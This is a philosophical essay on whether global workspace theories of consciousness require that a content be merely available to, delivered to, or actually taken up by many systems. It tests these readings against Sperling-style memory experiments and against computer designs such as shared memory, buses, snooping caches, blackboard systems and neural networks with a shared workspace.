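Philosophers who agree that consciousness involves availability disagree about what a content must be available to. Chalmers requires availability to a wide range of behaviour, Tye to belief and desire, and Prinz only to working memory. Tye and Prinz also restrict the kind of content that can be conscious, so neither thinks availability is sufficient.

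### Fame and its aftermath

The clearest argument for requiring actual effects comes from Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*. He thinks that any theory of consciousness must answer what he calls the Hard Question, which is "And Then What Happens?" It isn't enough to say that some content becomes strongly active or enters a special state. A theorist also has to explain how it goes on to influence everything else. His argument runs roughly like this:

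1. A theory of consciousness has to explain what conscious contents do, such as dominating a person's thoughts and controlling what she does next.
2. Once a theory has explained these effects, there is no further property of being conscious left to explain.
3. A content that is only in a position to have these effects doesn't yet have them.
4. So a content with none of the normal effects is not conscious.

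Dennett illustrates the third premise with a novelist called Jim. On Tuesday, Jim's first novel has some enthusiastic readers, his picture is about to appear on the cover of *Time*, and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show. On Wednesday morning, an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else. Jim has everything that normally makes a person famous, but he doesn't become famous. Dennett holds that fame consists in its normal aftermath rather than causing it, and that the same is true of consciousness. He therefore calls it covertly incoherent to suppose that a content could be conscious for a few milliseconds with none of that aftermath.

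Some of Dennett's other statements fit the availability reading. He endorses Dehaene and Naccache's claim that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state. In a note, he says that a content has to stay active only long enough to make the information available to a variety of processes. In his abstract, he describes consciousness both as "mutual accessibility" and as a matter of actual influence over time. His remark that consciousness requires "some actualization of the potential" probably reconciles these statements best. On this interpretation, a content must have some effects to be conscious, but most of its possible effects can go unrealised.

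The story of Jim is persuasive because fame, by definition, depends on other people's attention. But Jim's novel was already published on Tuesday, and the earthquake didn't change that. A book is published when people can get it, whether or not they read it. Dennett needs a reason to think that consciousness is more like fame than like publication, and the story doesn't provide one.

Dennett's own comparison with money suggests that availability could be enough. He mocks the idea that experience has an intrinsic feel apart from its causes and effects by imagining naive Americans who believe that dollars have a value beyond what anyone can exchange them for. He is right that there is no such extra value, but the value that dollars do have is dispositional, so a banknote in a drawer is still worth something. A defender of availability can therefore reject an intrinsic feel as firmly as Dennett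 does and still hold that a content needs no actual effects to be conscious.

The argument also doesn't justify its step from having powers to exercising them. Dennett says that the functional competences global availability provides are the ones consciousness was supposed to enable. But a person can have a competence without currently using it. If consciousness gives a content certain powers, it doesn't follow that the content is conscious only while exercising them.

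Dennett's best answer is that in a brain these powers come from actual influence. Contents compete, and those that can't recruit enough specialist systems to sustain them fade. A content with no influence at all would therefore never have become widely available. This may well be true, but the systems that help a content into the workspace needn't be the ones that could use it afterwards. In Dehaene's model, for instance, the loop that sustains a content runs between the workspace and the process that supplied it. So a content could have some influence on its way into the workspace without being taken up by speech, memory or planning.

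### A content that lapses unread

If "Zhuangzi" leaves the student's workspace before anything reads it, Dennett has to say that she was never conscious of the name, while Chalmers can say that she was. Many people will lean towards Dennett if the name lasts only a few milliseconds, but that may be because the episode is so brief, not because nothing read the name.

Suppose that a severe pain stays in the workspace for a full minute and, by chance, no other system reads it. It is hard to believe that the pain would go unfelt, but anyone who imagines it will almost certainly also imagine wanting it to stop and dreading the next few seconds. Those reactions would involve uptake by the systems for evaluation and planning, and without them it isn't clear that we are imagining a pain at all.

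A fair test would compare two contents that last equally long, say a fifth of a second, where many consumers read one and none read the other. Few people are likely to have a firm intuition about whether the unread one is also conscious.

Yet this is the comparison that separates the two readings, so the case of the unread content gives little support to either.

### Consumers that cannot respond

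Chalmers discusses a more realistic case, in which a patient under general anaesthesia might still have experiences. He isn't sure this happens, but suggests that the contents could be available while the systems that would use them are mostly shut down. The information would have reached a place from which it could have directed behaviour if the motor cortex and other systems had been working normally.

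This changes what "available" means. If a content must be readable by consumers *as they are now*, blocking all of them makes it unavailable, and the person is not conscious of it. If it only has to be readable by consumers in working order, which is Chalmers's sense, it stays available throughout the block and she is conscious of it. On the uptake reading, she is unconscious of it whichever sense of "available" is used, provided that the block prevents any response.

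The intuition that a block wouldn't end experience has some support from real patients. Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, describes people who have lost all ability to produce or understand language but clearly still see and feel pain, and others who are completely paralysed. He sees no reason to think that someone with both conditions would stop having experiences. He also describes a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When Adrian Owen and colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis, she showed the same pattern of brain activity as healthy people, and the activity lasted 30 seconds, until they asked her to stop.

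These cases are good evidence that experience doesn't depend on speech or movement. But the paralysed person can still remember and reason, and Owen's patient evidently understood the request and acted on it in imagination, so none of the cases shows what would happen if every consumer stopped at once. Anaesthesia doesn't show it either. Block reports that many anaesthetics seem to work by disabling connections with the thalamus, and this may do much more than stop the consumers.

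Chalmers's version also needs a limit on which faults we may imagine away. Block describes a patient, G.K., who can identify a single object on either side but, when there are objects on both sides, says he doesn't see the one on the left. Yet a face he says he doesn't see activates a face-sensitive area of his brain almost as strongly as one he reports seeing. If G.K.'s attention had been working normally, the face would have been available for report, so if we may imagine away any fault, he is conscious of the face by definition. Chalmers can avoid this by requiring that the content has already reached the place from which healthy consumers would read it, but his view then depends on being able to say where that place is.

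### Extra modules and idle links

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use thought experiments to decide which published requirements to drop. In one, they add a module that only sends information. This case counts against requiring *every* module to receive a content, but it doesn't favour availability over uptake, because the new module can neither read the content nor respond to it.

The same example also helps clarify what "sufficiently many" could mean. Suppose an engineer adds a thousand such modules to a system with ten ordinary ones. If a content had to reach half of all modules to be conscious, the system would lose consciousness even though its original ten modules still worked as before. Nothing would change if the content only had to reach a certain number of modules. The intuition therefore supports a requirement about the number or kind of consumers over one about their proportion.

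Their other example starts with a workspace that connects to different modules at different times. An engineer then gives it permanent connections to all of them, but leaves some inactive at any given moment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that installing the last connection couldn't end the system's consciousness, so they conclude that consciousness doesn't require a changing set of connections.

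The reverse case is a bigger problem for the availability reading. Suppose a content must be available to three consumers to be conscious, and only two can read it. An engineer then installs a working link to a third consumer, which doesn't use it. The content becomes conscious on the availability reading, even though no signal in the system has changed, but stays unconscious on the uptake reading. Anyone who finds it incredible that adding an unused link could make a content conscious has a reason to prefer the uptake reading.

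But both examples rely on the feeling that such a small change couldn't make so large a difference, and that feeling is unreliable. Any view with a threshold implies that some small change matters. On the uptake reading, a slight response from one more consumer could make a content conscious, which is also hard to believe. The send-only module is more convincing because it leaves the original consumers unchanged, so it doesn't rely on this feeling alone.

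### Sperling's twelve letters

A 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling shows how much the choice of condition matters for ordinary vision. In the version that Block describes, people saw three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but could name only about four. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone soon after the letters had gone, to tell people whether to name the top, middle or bottom row. They could name all or nearly all of the letters in that row.

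People didn't know in advance which row the tone would indicate. If they could name three or four letters from any of the three rows, then 9 to 12 letters must still have been retrievable when the tone sounded. Sperling got the same results whether he showed the letters for 15 milliseconds or for 500.

Chalmers describes a version with nine letters, of which people can report three. He says that all nine were plausibly available until the process of accessing some of them destroyed the availability of the others. This is true of each letter taken separately, but not of all the letters together. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the experiment supports

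for every letter x, ◇(she reports x)

but not

◇(for every letter x, she reports x).

A viewer who can report any one letter in a display, but not all of them, is like a diner who has enough money for any one dish on the menu, but not for all of them. Chalmers's condition requires only that each letter be available, so he can count the viewer as conscious of them all.

The availability reading gives a smaller number because it counts only letters already in the workspace, which seems to hold about four items. The table shows how many particular letters would be conscious just before the tone, assuming the workspace is full of letters.

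| Condition | Conscious letters | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Block's view of experience | Almost all 12 | People say that they see them |
| Chalmers's direct availability | 9 to 12 | A cue could make any of them reportable |
| Availability reading | About 4 | Consumers can read only what is in the workspace |
| Delivery reading | 0 to 4 | Some letters in the workspace may not have gone out yet |
| Uptake reading | 0 to 4 | Some may not have changed many consumers yet |

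These numbers concern the identity of each letter. On every reading, a person could also be conscious that there are three rows of letters, because this more general fact may take up only one place in the workspace.

### Whether experience exceeds access

Block argues that people do experience nearly all the letters, so experience exceeds, or "overflows", what the workspace can hold. He relies on Sperling's experiment and a later one by Landman and colleagues, who showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then another set of rectangles in which one might have turned. A line pointed to one rectangle, and people had to say whether that rectangle had turned.

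The researchers estimated how many rectangles people had retained with a measure called Cowan's K. For a display of N items, it is

K = N(H − F),

where H is the proportion of changes that people detect and F is the proportion of unchanged items that they wrongly say have changed. Someone who detects 75% of changes among eight items and gives false alarms 25% of the time has a K of 8 × 0.5 = 4. Subtracting the false alarms corrects for guessing.

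K was about four when the line appeared only with the second display and almost eight when it appeared with the first. When the line appeared during the blank, after the first rectangles had gone, K was between six and seven, even when people had to wait up to 1.5 seconds for it. They evidently still had information about most of the rectangles during the blank and lost it when the second display arrived.

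Sligte and colleagues found a similar pattern with up to 32 items. Practised viewers retained about 16 late in the blank period, but only slightly more than four once the new display came on. A flash of light interfered with what people retained immediately after the first display but had no effect about a second later, so what they retained by then wasn't just an afterimage in the eye. A patterned image at that later point did reduce the number, to the usual limit of working memory.

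People in these experiments say that they see all or almost all of the items, and the results confirm that they retain more information than they can normally report. Block argues that if their reports are right, experience has a larger capacity than the workspace and must depend at least partly on different machinery. He also cites evidence that visual areas at the back of the brain can respond strongly to a stimulus that doesn't activate the frontal areas associated with access. If these responses are enough for experience when they involve feedback between visual areas, they explain how people could experience more than they can access. This explanation fails if experience also requires workspace activity.

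Block thinks experience exceeds a kind of access that is almost exactly what the availability reading requires. He calls it accessibility in the narrow sense and describes it as partly actual and partly potential, because the content has already reached the workspace but consumers may or may not use it.

#### What workspace theorists reply

Dehaene and his colleagues deny that people see all the letters. They argue that viewers know they can turn their attention to any part of a scene and get information from it, and that this knowledge gives them an "illusion of seeing" everything at once. Their main evidence is change blindness, in which people fail to notice large differences between two pictures that alternate with a blank screen between them.

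Block answers that people could see the object that changes and still fail to compare it with what was there before. This seems right. He reports that Daniel Simons and Ronald Rensink, two of the psychologists who originated the change-blindness experiments, later accepted that the results don't show that people represent little of a scene. He adds that people say they see whole arrays even when nobody asks them to report particular items, so their impression doesn't come from noticing how easily they can report the items.

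He also cites an experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues. They showed people two groups of 12 dots in quick succession, which together filled all but one square of a five-by-five grid. People's ability to find the empty square almost perfectly matched how complete the grid looked to people in a separate test. This is good evidence that such judgements track something real in perception. But people may have seen the dots as one pattern, and they had to use that pattern to do the task, so the result isn't evidence of experience without access.

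An experiment on reading that Block himself describes gives stronger evidence for an illusion. George McConkie and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and scrambled all the text on a screen except a few letters to the left of where each reader was looking and 15 to the right. The readers still thought the whole page was normal. Block classes this as a mistake in thinking, because people don't realise that they build up their impression of a page over several glances. Even so, people can evidently be wrong about how much detail they are taking in at a given moment.

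Workspace theorists don't have to say that Sperling's viewers were so badly mistaken. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* mentions the possibility that people experience the gist of a scene and know that there are details without experiencing each one. If Sperling's viewers were conscious that letters filled the array, they could truthfully say that they saw all the letters, even if they were conscious of only a few particular shapes. The tone would then bring other letters into the workspace, and so into experience, for the first time. Block finds this hard to believe about Landman's rectangles, because people look straight at the rectangles for half a second and say they see the orientations clearly.

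Another reply accepts that people experience almost every letter but insists that they can access them too. Chalmers takes this approach, and Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, also interprets the evidence so that experience and accessibility stay linked. This reply requires a looser notion of accessibility, which Block says includes too much, because attention can also amplify representations that everyone agrees are unconscious. Marisa Carrasco and colleagues found that drawing people's attention to one side made a striped pattern there look higher in contrast, and Block thinks the effect is large enough to make an invisible pattern visible. If being one shift of attention away from the workspace were enough for consciousness, the invisible pattern would have been conscious before attention shifted to it. Chalmers would need to explain why the letters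 are *directly* available and the pattern is not.

Phillips (2015) lists two supporters of access theories, Baars and Tye, along with Block, among those who have taken Sperling's results as evidence of overflow, and notes that numerous critics disagree. Tye can consistently accept that experience is rich if letters outside working memory are still poised to affect belief. This is harder for Baars, because the workspace is supposed to explain which contents are conscious.

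Counting letters may also be misleading. According to *Symposium on Gross and Flombaum*, Block and many of his critics assume that vision passes information through a series of memory stores, each smaller than the one before. Gross and Flombaum challenge this assumption by appealing to probabilistic processes at several levels. If the brain can represent a letter more or less precisely, there may be no exact number of letters in any store, and someone could have a rough impression of all twelve letters without having twelve complete ones in mind.

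The experiments are strong evidence that people briefly retain more than they can report, but weaker evidence that they experience all of it in detail. The reply that they experience the gist fits Sperling's results without implying that anyone is much mistaken. It also doesn't help decide between availability and uptake, because on both readings people aren't conscious of the letters that never enter the workspace.

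### Wide influence without consciousness

So far the worry has been that uptake might not be necessary for consciousness. Schwitzgebel's example of racist assumptions suggested that it might not be sufficient either, and he gives a second example. Someone giving a talk may want to impress her colleagues. This goal might affect her choice of examples, her posture, her jokes and how she answers questions, even though she isn't thinking about it from one moment to the next. If wide influence were sufficient for consciousness, she would be conscious of the goal throughout the talk.

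A defender of the uptake reading can again reply that only uptake *from the workspace* counts. Perhaps the speaker thought about impressing her colleagues before she began, and her other systems adjusted then. Those adjustments could last through the talk while other things occupied her workspace. If an experimenter could replace the contents of her workspace halfway through the talk, the goal of impressing her colleagues would still influence her.

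This reply works only if we can identify the workspace without relying on wide influence. Schwitzgebel says that being in the workspace *just is* being available to influence a wide range of processes, and on that definition the goal may well be in it. A workspace theorist who wants to exclude the goal has to appeal to another feature, such as limited capacity, competition for entry or ignition.

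Dennett can't so easily say that the goal is in the wrong place, because he denies that contents have to go anywhere to become conscious. He describes conscious contents as having "clout", or control over what happens next, and the speaker's goal seems to have plenty of that. He could answer that the *kind* of influence matters. In an experiment by Debner and Jacoby that he mentions, people briefly saw a word, then were given the first letters of a word and had to complete it with any word except the one they had just seen. They could do this only if they were aware of the word they had seen. Otherwise, they tended to give that word.

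So an unconscious word can influence what people say without letting them decide what to do about it. The speaker's goal may be similar. She could stop trying to impress her colleagues if she noticed that she was doing it, but until then the goal affects her and she can't weigh or reject it. This answer is plausible, but it reintroduces availability. Most people who consciously see a word have no instruction to avoid it, so what distinguishes their perception must be that they could avoid the word if they had a reason to.

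Schwitzgebel considers another answer, which is that contents in the workspace are generally open to introspection, while the speaker's goal is not. He thinks this answer carries a substantial empirical risk. If introspection often fails to reach contents that other systems can access, a workspace theorist must either accept that people have many conscious states they can't introspect, or define the workspace by introspection, which would turn the theory into a higher-order theory.

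The availability reading may not need this extra requirement. On that reading, the unnoticed goal is unconscious because it isn't available to speech, planning or deliberate reasoning either, even though it affects how they work. The difficult case would be a goal that she could mention, reason about and plan around but couldn't introspect. It is hard to see how someone could tell her colleagues that she wanted to impress them if she couldn't notice that she did.

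## Shared memory, shared buses and message passing

Contents that many systems could read but none does are hard to find in a brain, but ordinary computers hold billions of them. Engineers have also built machines in which every component receives every message, and others in which a message goes only to the components on a list. They chose between these designs for speed and cost, without considering consciousness, which makes the designs a useful test of the three readings.

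### Shared memory

In a shared-memory computer, several processors connect to one store of numbered locations. A processor writes by sending the store an address and a value, and reads by sending an address and waiting for the value. Suppose one processor measures the temperature of a room and writes 22 at location 1,000. The store keeps the number but sends nothing to the other processors, so they continue as they would have if the number had been 23.

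Any of the processors could read the temperature from location 1,000, so it is available to all of them, but the shared memory has not delivered it to any of them. The shared memory therefore meets the workspace condition if the condition requires only availability, but not if it requires delivery or uptake.

If two processors try to read the temperature at the same moment, one may have to wait, but it is still available to both because only the readers are competing. A bigger doubt about availability is that a processor reads location 1,000 only if its program contains an instruction to do so. Programs that need fresh values often check a location repeatedly, which programmers call polling. The temperature is "available" both to a polling processor, which will soon pick up any new value, and to a processor running a chess program, which has the wiring and permission to read it but never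 will.

### Shared buses

A bus is a set of wires that connects several devices. Only one device can send at a time, so a circuit called an arbiter selects the next sender. The sender puts an address on some of the wires and a value on others, and both reach every device almost at once. Each device compares the address with its own, and only the one that matches copies the value. Early Ethernet networks worked in much the same way. Every computer on a shared cable received every packet of data and discarded those addressed to other machines.

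A value on a bus is therefore delivered to every device but usually taken up by only one. The other devices take up the address, because the circuit that checks it ends up in a different state for different addresses. But they would have ended up in the same state if the sender had put a temperature of 23 on the wires instead of 22, so they have not taken up the temperature.

Whether the temperature was also available to them depends on how they work. Most Ethernet cards have a "promiscuous mode" in which they accept every packet, so a card that discards a packet could have kept it. But if a device's address check is fixed, the value reaches its input and the device cannot read it, so the value is delivered without being available. The delivery reading is therefore not just a stricter version of the availability reading, although what is delivered is usually also available.

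A bus resembles a workspace in some ways that shared memory doesn't. It carries one message at a time, devices compete to use it, and every message goes to all of them. But the arbiter normally picks a sender by rank or by turn, regardless of how important the message is. The bus also doesn't store messages, so each one is lost when the next starts unless a device has copied it.

### Snooping caches

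Modern processors each keep copies of recently used values in a cache, a small, fast memory. When one processor changes a value, other caches may still hold the old one. To deal with this, a method called snooping has each cache monitor the bus for addresses it holds. Engineers use this method in two main ways.

With write-invalidate, the processor that changes the temperature sends out only the address. Every cache with a copy marks it as out of date and has to fetch the new value if its processor reads it. With write-update, the processor sends the new value along with the address, and every cache with a copy overwrites its copy.

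Under write-invalidate, the other caches would be in the same state whether the new temperature was 22 or 23. They receive a signal that the temperature has changed, but not the new value, like an alerting system that responds to any new arrival. Under write-update, they receive the new value.

The new temperature is probably available under write-invalidate too, but this depends on what we count as the workspace, which a wiring diagram doesn't settle. The temperature may exist only in the cache of the processor that wrote it, and another processor can get it only by using the bus. It is already in the workspace if we count the whole memory system, including the caches, but if the workspace is the bus, it can't enter until the arbiter grants access.

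With write-update, whether the temperature has been taken up also depends on what counts as the consumer. The cache has stored the temperature, but the program running on that processor may never read it. This is uptake if the consumer is the processor together with its cache, but if the consumer is the program, the temperature has only been made available.

With both methods, a program that reads the temperature gets the current value, so the choice between them affects only how fast programs run. It would be strange if consciousness depended on that choice. A defender of the availability reading can count this in its favour, since the value is available either way. But a defender of the uptake reading can avoid the problem by treating programs as the consumers, so that neither method produces uptake until a program reads the value.

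### Directories and mailboxes

Snooping takes a lot of work in a large machine, because every cache has to check everything on the bus. Larger machines often use a directory instead, a table that records which caches hold a copy of each piece of memory. When a processor changes a value, the directory sends messages only to the caches listed as holding a copy.

Other machines have no common memory. Each processor has a mailbox that only it can read, and to share a value, a processor has to send it to a specific mailbox. This is point-to-point access, even if all the messages pass through one central switch.

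Both schemes save traffic, but the sender has to know which processes will need the message. The searchers for Baars's lost child did not know who would need theirs. Shanahan (2010) gives another example in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*. A schoolboy looks at some toy bricks and imagines fitting them together in an S shape. His brain has a process for loading a toy catapult, which normally handles foam balls and has never handled bricks. Because the image goes out to every process, the catapult process can respond to it, and the boy sees that the bricks would make a missile. A directory listing only processes that had used bricks before would have left out the catapult process. With shared memory, the catapult process could have found the image only if it had been checking.

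### Eight processors and a single write

Suppose a machine has eight processors, and processor 1 writes the new temperature. In the designs that use caches, processors 2, 3 and 4 have the old temperature in theirs. "Many" again means at least three, and a processor's cache counts as part of that processor. On the plain bus, processor 1 addresses the value to processor 2, and the other devices could be set to accept it. The table counts only the other seven processors, just after the write and before any of their programs has read the value.

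| Design | Messages | Available to | Delivered to | Taken up by | Availability reading | Delivery reading | Uptake reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Shared memory without caches | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Shared bus, addressed to processor 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Snooping, write-invalidate | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Snooping, write-update | 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
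| Directory, write-invalidate | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Mailbox of processor 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The directory's eight messages are one request to write, three notices to the caches on the list, three acknowledgements and one grant of permission to write. Real machines vary in the details.

The number of reads by programs is zero in every row, but the designs differ in how many further messages a read would need. If processor 2 reads the temperature, shared memory needs two, a request and a reply. Write-update and the mailbox need none, because the value is already at processor 2. Write-invalidate also needs two messages, but its reply travels over the bus and so reaches all seven processors. A request from a single consumer is therefore enough for the temperature to meet the delivery reading.

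The result for the uptake condition is just as easy to change. If processor 4's cache had recently dropped its copy to make room for other data, only two caches would have taken up the new temperature under write-update, and the condition would not have been met.

Processor 1 could also reach all seven processors by writing a separate message to each one's mailbox, but this would be pairwise communication without a central exchange.

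### A channel or a store

Workspace theorists sometimes describe the workspace as holding contents and sometimes as carrying them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say its most important function is to be a central "repository" of information available to the processors, though they add that it isn't a passive one. This sounds like shared memory. Shanahan describes it as a "communications infrastructure" that lets local activity have widespread influence, which sounds more like a bus.

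He wants to prevent the mistake of thinking of the workspace as a special region of the brain where everything comes together. He therefore contrasts a communication system with a place, and does not directly contrast a channel with a store. But he also notes that a conventional computer has an active processor and a passive memory, while the brain has no such division. Someone who accepts both points has good reason to doubt that the brain's workspace is much like shared memory.

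Shanahan proposes that the infrastructure is the web of long nerve fibres linking distant brain regions. He draws on a study by Hagmann and colleagues, who divided the human cortex into 66 regions and found that these formed six densely connected groups linked by 12 hubs. Shanahan calls the hubs and their main links the connective core. Influence funnels into the core and fans out again, and because the core's capacity is limited, groups of processes must compete for it. He warns that a nerve pathway between two regions doesn't guarantee that one influences the other, and that correlated activity shows actual influence but not potential influence.

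He also thinks the workspace can connect any two processes, "like a telephone exchange". The same hub might therefore broadcast at one moment and connect two processes privately at the next.

Shanahan thinks of the workspace as a channel, but he doesn't consistently require delivery or uptake. He borrows Gregory Bateson's definition of information as "a difference that makes a difference", and says that a signal in a wire connected to nothing has no influence. He also agrees with Dennett that we can attribute system-wide influence to an event only in retrospect. Both remarks suggest the uptake reading. But he then imagines a woman looking at a red patch in a painting by Mark Rothko. The patch could remind her of a traffic light or prompt her to photograph a sunset, but most of the processes that could respond in such ways never affect what she does. Shanahan asks whether her experience would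 be any different if they were missing. He answers that, if anything constitutes being conscious, it is the mechanism that makes all these possibilities available "even when they are not actualized".

This is close to the availability reading, but the example doesn't quite support it. Shanahan supposes that the red patch already influences the idle processes, but that they don't affect her outward behaviour. They may therefore have taken it up without using it.

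Unlike most workspace theorists, he denies that the receivers must all get the same signal. He requires instead that each receiver be able to receive a range of signals from the source and respond differently to them. This makes it harder to tell a broadcast from a post office that delivers a different letter to every house. He could reply that in a broadcast all the signals depend on one sender's state, so they all change if that state changes.

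The distinction between a channel and a store may also be less sharp in a brain than in a computer, where a bus can send values and shared memory can hold them independently. On Dehaene's account, a content stays in the workspace because neurons keep exchanging signals about it, so the same activity both holds and transmits it.

### Blackboards and production systems

Baars took his blackboard from computing, where Shanahan finds an even earlier anticipation of the workspace. In 1959 Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a program with many-to-one communication, in which many "demons" shout at a single decision-making demon and only the loudest affects it. In his published comments on Selfridge's paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that the conscious part of thought might be what the demons shout "for each other to hear", which would make the communication one-to-many.

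The best-known blackboard program is Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken sentences. Its specialists, called knowledge sources, dealt with syllables, words, grammar and so on. They communicated only by posting hypotheses on a shared blackboard. A hypothesis might be that a certain word began at a certain moment in the recording. Each hypothesis had a rating, which other knowledge sources could raise or lower.

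A monitoring program detected changes to the blackboard and identified which knowledge sources might be able to respond. A scheduler then ranked the possible responses and ran the most promising. Every new hypothesis was therefore available to all the knowledge sources, but only a few were alerted to it, and fewer still examined it. On the availability reading, all the hypotheses on the blackboard meet the condition at once, including hundreds that contradict each other, while few would meet it on the uptake reading. The blackboard had room for rival hypotheses, so they competed only for processing time. Baars's version is stricter, because a message has to win a competition before it can go on the blackboard.

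A production system divides the work even more finely. It consists of many if-then rules and a working memory that holds the current facts and goals. On each cycle, the system compares the rules with the working memory, finds those whose conditions hold, and usually carries out one of them. A rule might be: *if the goal is to say a name, and there is a name in working memory, then say it.*

When "Zhuangzi" enters working memory, a simple system checks it against every rule, so it is delivered to all of them. Many systems also store partial matches. If the goal isn't in working memory yet, the system records that the rule above is half satisfied, with "Zhuangzi" as the name. This record would be different if the name were "Kant", so the rule has taken up the name without acting on it. Whether enough rules do this to satisfy the uptake reading depends on how many mention names. It is also questionable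 whether a single rule is a consumer in the sense that speech or memory is.

### Architectures with a built-in broadcast

Later programs brought the theory from psychology back into computing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention CMattie, a simple program that arranged university seminars by exchanging emails in ordinary language, and its successor IDA. The computer scientist Stan Franklin and his group developed IDA for the US Navy to help assign sailors to new posts.

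IDA contains many small programs called codelets, each of which does one job. Some look for information that might deserve attention and form coalitions around it. The coalition with the highest activation wins, and IDA broadcasts that coalition's content to every codelet. Only codelets that recognise something they can use, such as a sailor's preferred location, respond, and they may then set off a longer plan.

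LIDA, a later architecture that adds learning, comes closer to guaranteeing uptake. It repeats a cycle of perceiving, selecting and acting several times a second. Each broadcast goes to the system that selects actions and to several memory systems, which learn from it. If this learning always happens, every broadcast changes several of the systems that receive it, even when LIDA takes no external action.

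Franklin called IDA conscious in a functional sense and didn't claim it had experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini complain that researchers in this tradition generally don't defend explicit conditions for consciousness, which makes it hard to judge whether their programs have a workspace. The complaint seems fair, though the Conscious Turing Machine is more explicit than most.

Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum proposed this mathematical model, in which a very large number of processors compete to place a single chunk of information in a short-term memory. The competition works like a knockout tournament. With eight processors, there are seven contests in three rounds. In the simplest version, a chunk wins each contest with a probability equal to its side's share of the total intensity, and carries the combined intensity of both sides into the next round. Suppose four processors submit chunks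 with intensities 4, 2, 1 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 4/6 and then meets the winner of the other pair, so its chance of winning overall is

4/6 × 6/8 = 1/2.

This is exactly its share of the total intensity of 8, so its chance doesn't depend on which opponents it meets first.

The winning chunk then goes to all the processors at once. The Blums define the machine's conscious awareness as all the processors receiving this broadcast, which is the strictest form of the delivery reading. A processor that receives a chunk may do nothing with it. Processors can also form direct links over time and exchange information without using the short-term memory, which the Blums count as unconscious communication. The Blums offer a further account of why the machine would have feelings, so reception isn't meant to explain everything about experience.

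#### A workspace that modules learn to use

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, build the same kind of structure into neural networks, where the modules learn what to write and what to read. Each module k has an internal state h_k, a list of numbers, and the workspace consists of a few slots. At each stage, the modules compete to write to the slots. Either they contribute in proportion to how well they match a slot, or only the few that match best can write.

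Every module then compares its own state with each slot j and gives that slot a weight s_kj. It adds the weighted contents to its state:

h_k ← h_k + Σ_j s_kj v_j,

where v_j is the content of slot j after a learned transformation. The weights come from a function called softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If a module gives two slots scores of 5 and 0, the weights are about 0.993 and 0.007.

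The paper describes the workspace in three ways: it broadcasts to all modules, all modules can read it, and it is accessible to all of them. These phrases could describe three different designs, but in the equation every module reads the workspace at every stage, and every slot has a nonzero weight. Changing a slot therefore changes every module, unless the learned transformation cancels the difference between the old and new contents. The design thus fits all three descriptions in nearly every case.

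But some of this uptake is tiny. A module that gives a slot a weight of 0.007 barely changes in response to it, and the definition of uptake sets no minimum change. Selective reading makes this problem worse for the uptake interpretation, because the better a module is at ignoring irrelevant slots, the closer its response to them gets to zero, though it is never exactly zero.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether the workspace performed better than pairwise communication. The gain was small when the network had to track a hidden object in videos, with 71.3% correct against 70.8%. When it had to predict how balls would bounce, the size of the workspace made a large difference. The researchers scored how cleanly the network kept different balls apart, where higher is better. Pairwise communication scored 0.28. The workspace scored 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35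 with ten. This is good evidence that a bottleneck can be useful, at least on this task, but the scores don't measure how many modules used any particular content.

### Whether every multi-core computer has a workspace

An ordinary laptop has several cores, each a processor, that share one memory. The laptop keeps the current time where every program can read it. If a content is conscious as soon as many systems could read it, the laptop seems to be conscious of the time and of millions of other values. Hardly anyone believes this, so workspace theory looks far too easy to satisfy if availability is enough.

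Workspace theorists can easily say that the current time isn't in a workspace, but they need to explain why. In a reply to a comment on *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes the challenge as distinguishing available contents that are in the workspace from available contents that aren't.

One reply is that a workspace needs specialised consumers and that contents must compete to enter it. The cores in a laptop are often identical, and a program can write to memory without competing. But the programs on a laptop are highly specialised, so the specialisation requirement excludes the laptop only if we look at the hardware. The requirement may also exclude too much, because in some of Goyal and colleagues' networks each "specialist" is a position in an image, and all positions share the same learned rules.

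Competition is a better requirement, but it needs more detail. Many multi-core processors have a cache that all the cores can read. It is much smaller than the main memory, so values compete for room, and a value that no core has used recently tends to be replaced. A 32-megabyte cache divided into 64-byte blocks has 524,288 places. A theorist might say that this is far too many for a workspace, since the human one holds only a few items, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would disagree. They imagine a person whose working memory expands from seven items to ten thousand, and conclude that she would become "superconscious" rather than unconscious.

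They could still exclude the cache. Their own conditions require that the workspace's current contents influence what enters next, and that the workspace maintains and manipulates its contents, including in ways that make them more coherent. A cache does very little of this. These requirements are also enough to exclude the laptop's clock. They don't require consumers to take up the contents, so a defender of the availability reading can adopt them without giving up that reading.

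A second reply is that consumers must be *ready* to read. The chess program could read the temperature but has no tendency to do so, whereas a person's speech and planning systems are ready to respond to whatever she becomes conscious of. This readiness seems closer to what Block meant by "poised" than mere permission to read does. Requiring it also excludes most of a laptop's memory, since at most one or two programs are set up to respond to nearly any given value.

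But readiness can mean different things. If a consumer is ready to respond whenever something relevant appears, something has to tell relevant contents from irrelevant ones. When the consumer does this itself, as a rule in a production system does, it has to examine each content and so takes up at least part of it. This version of the availability reading becomes a weak uptake reading. A central monitor can examine the contents instead, as in Hearsay-II. Or the consumer might read only when it has some need of its own, as a person's speech system might consult the workspace only when someone asks her a question. In that case the consumer can be ready without having taken anything up, and the availability reading remains distinct.

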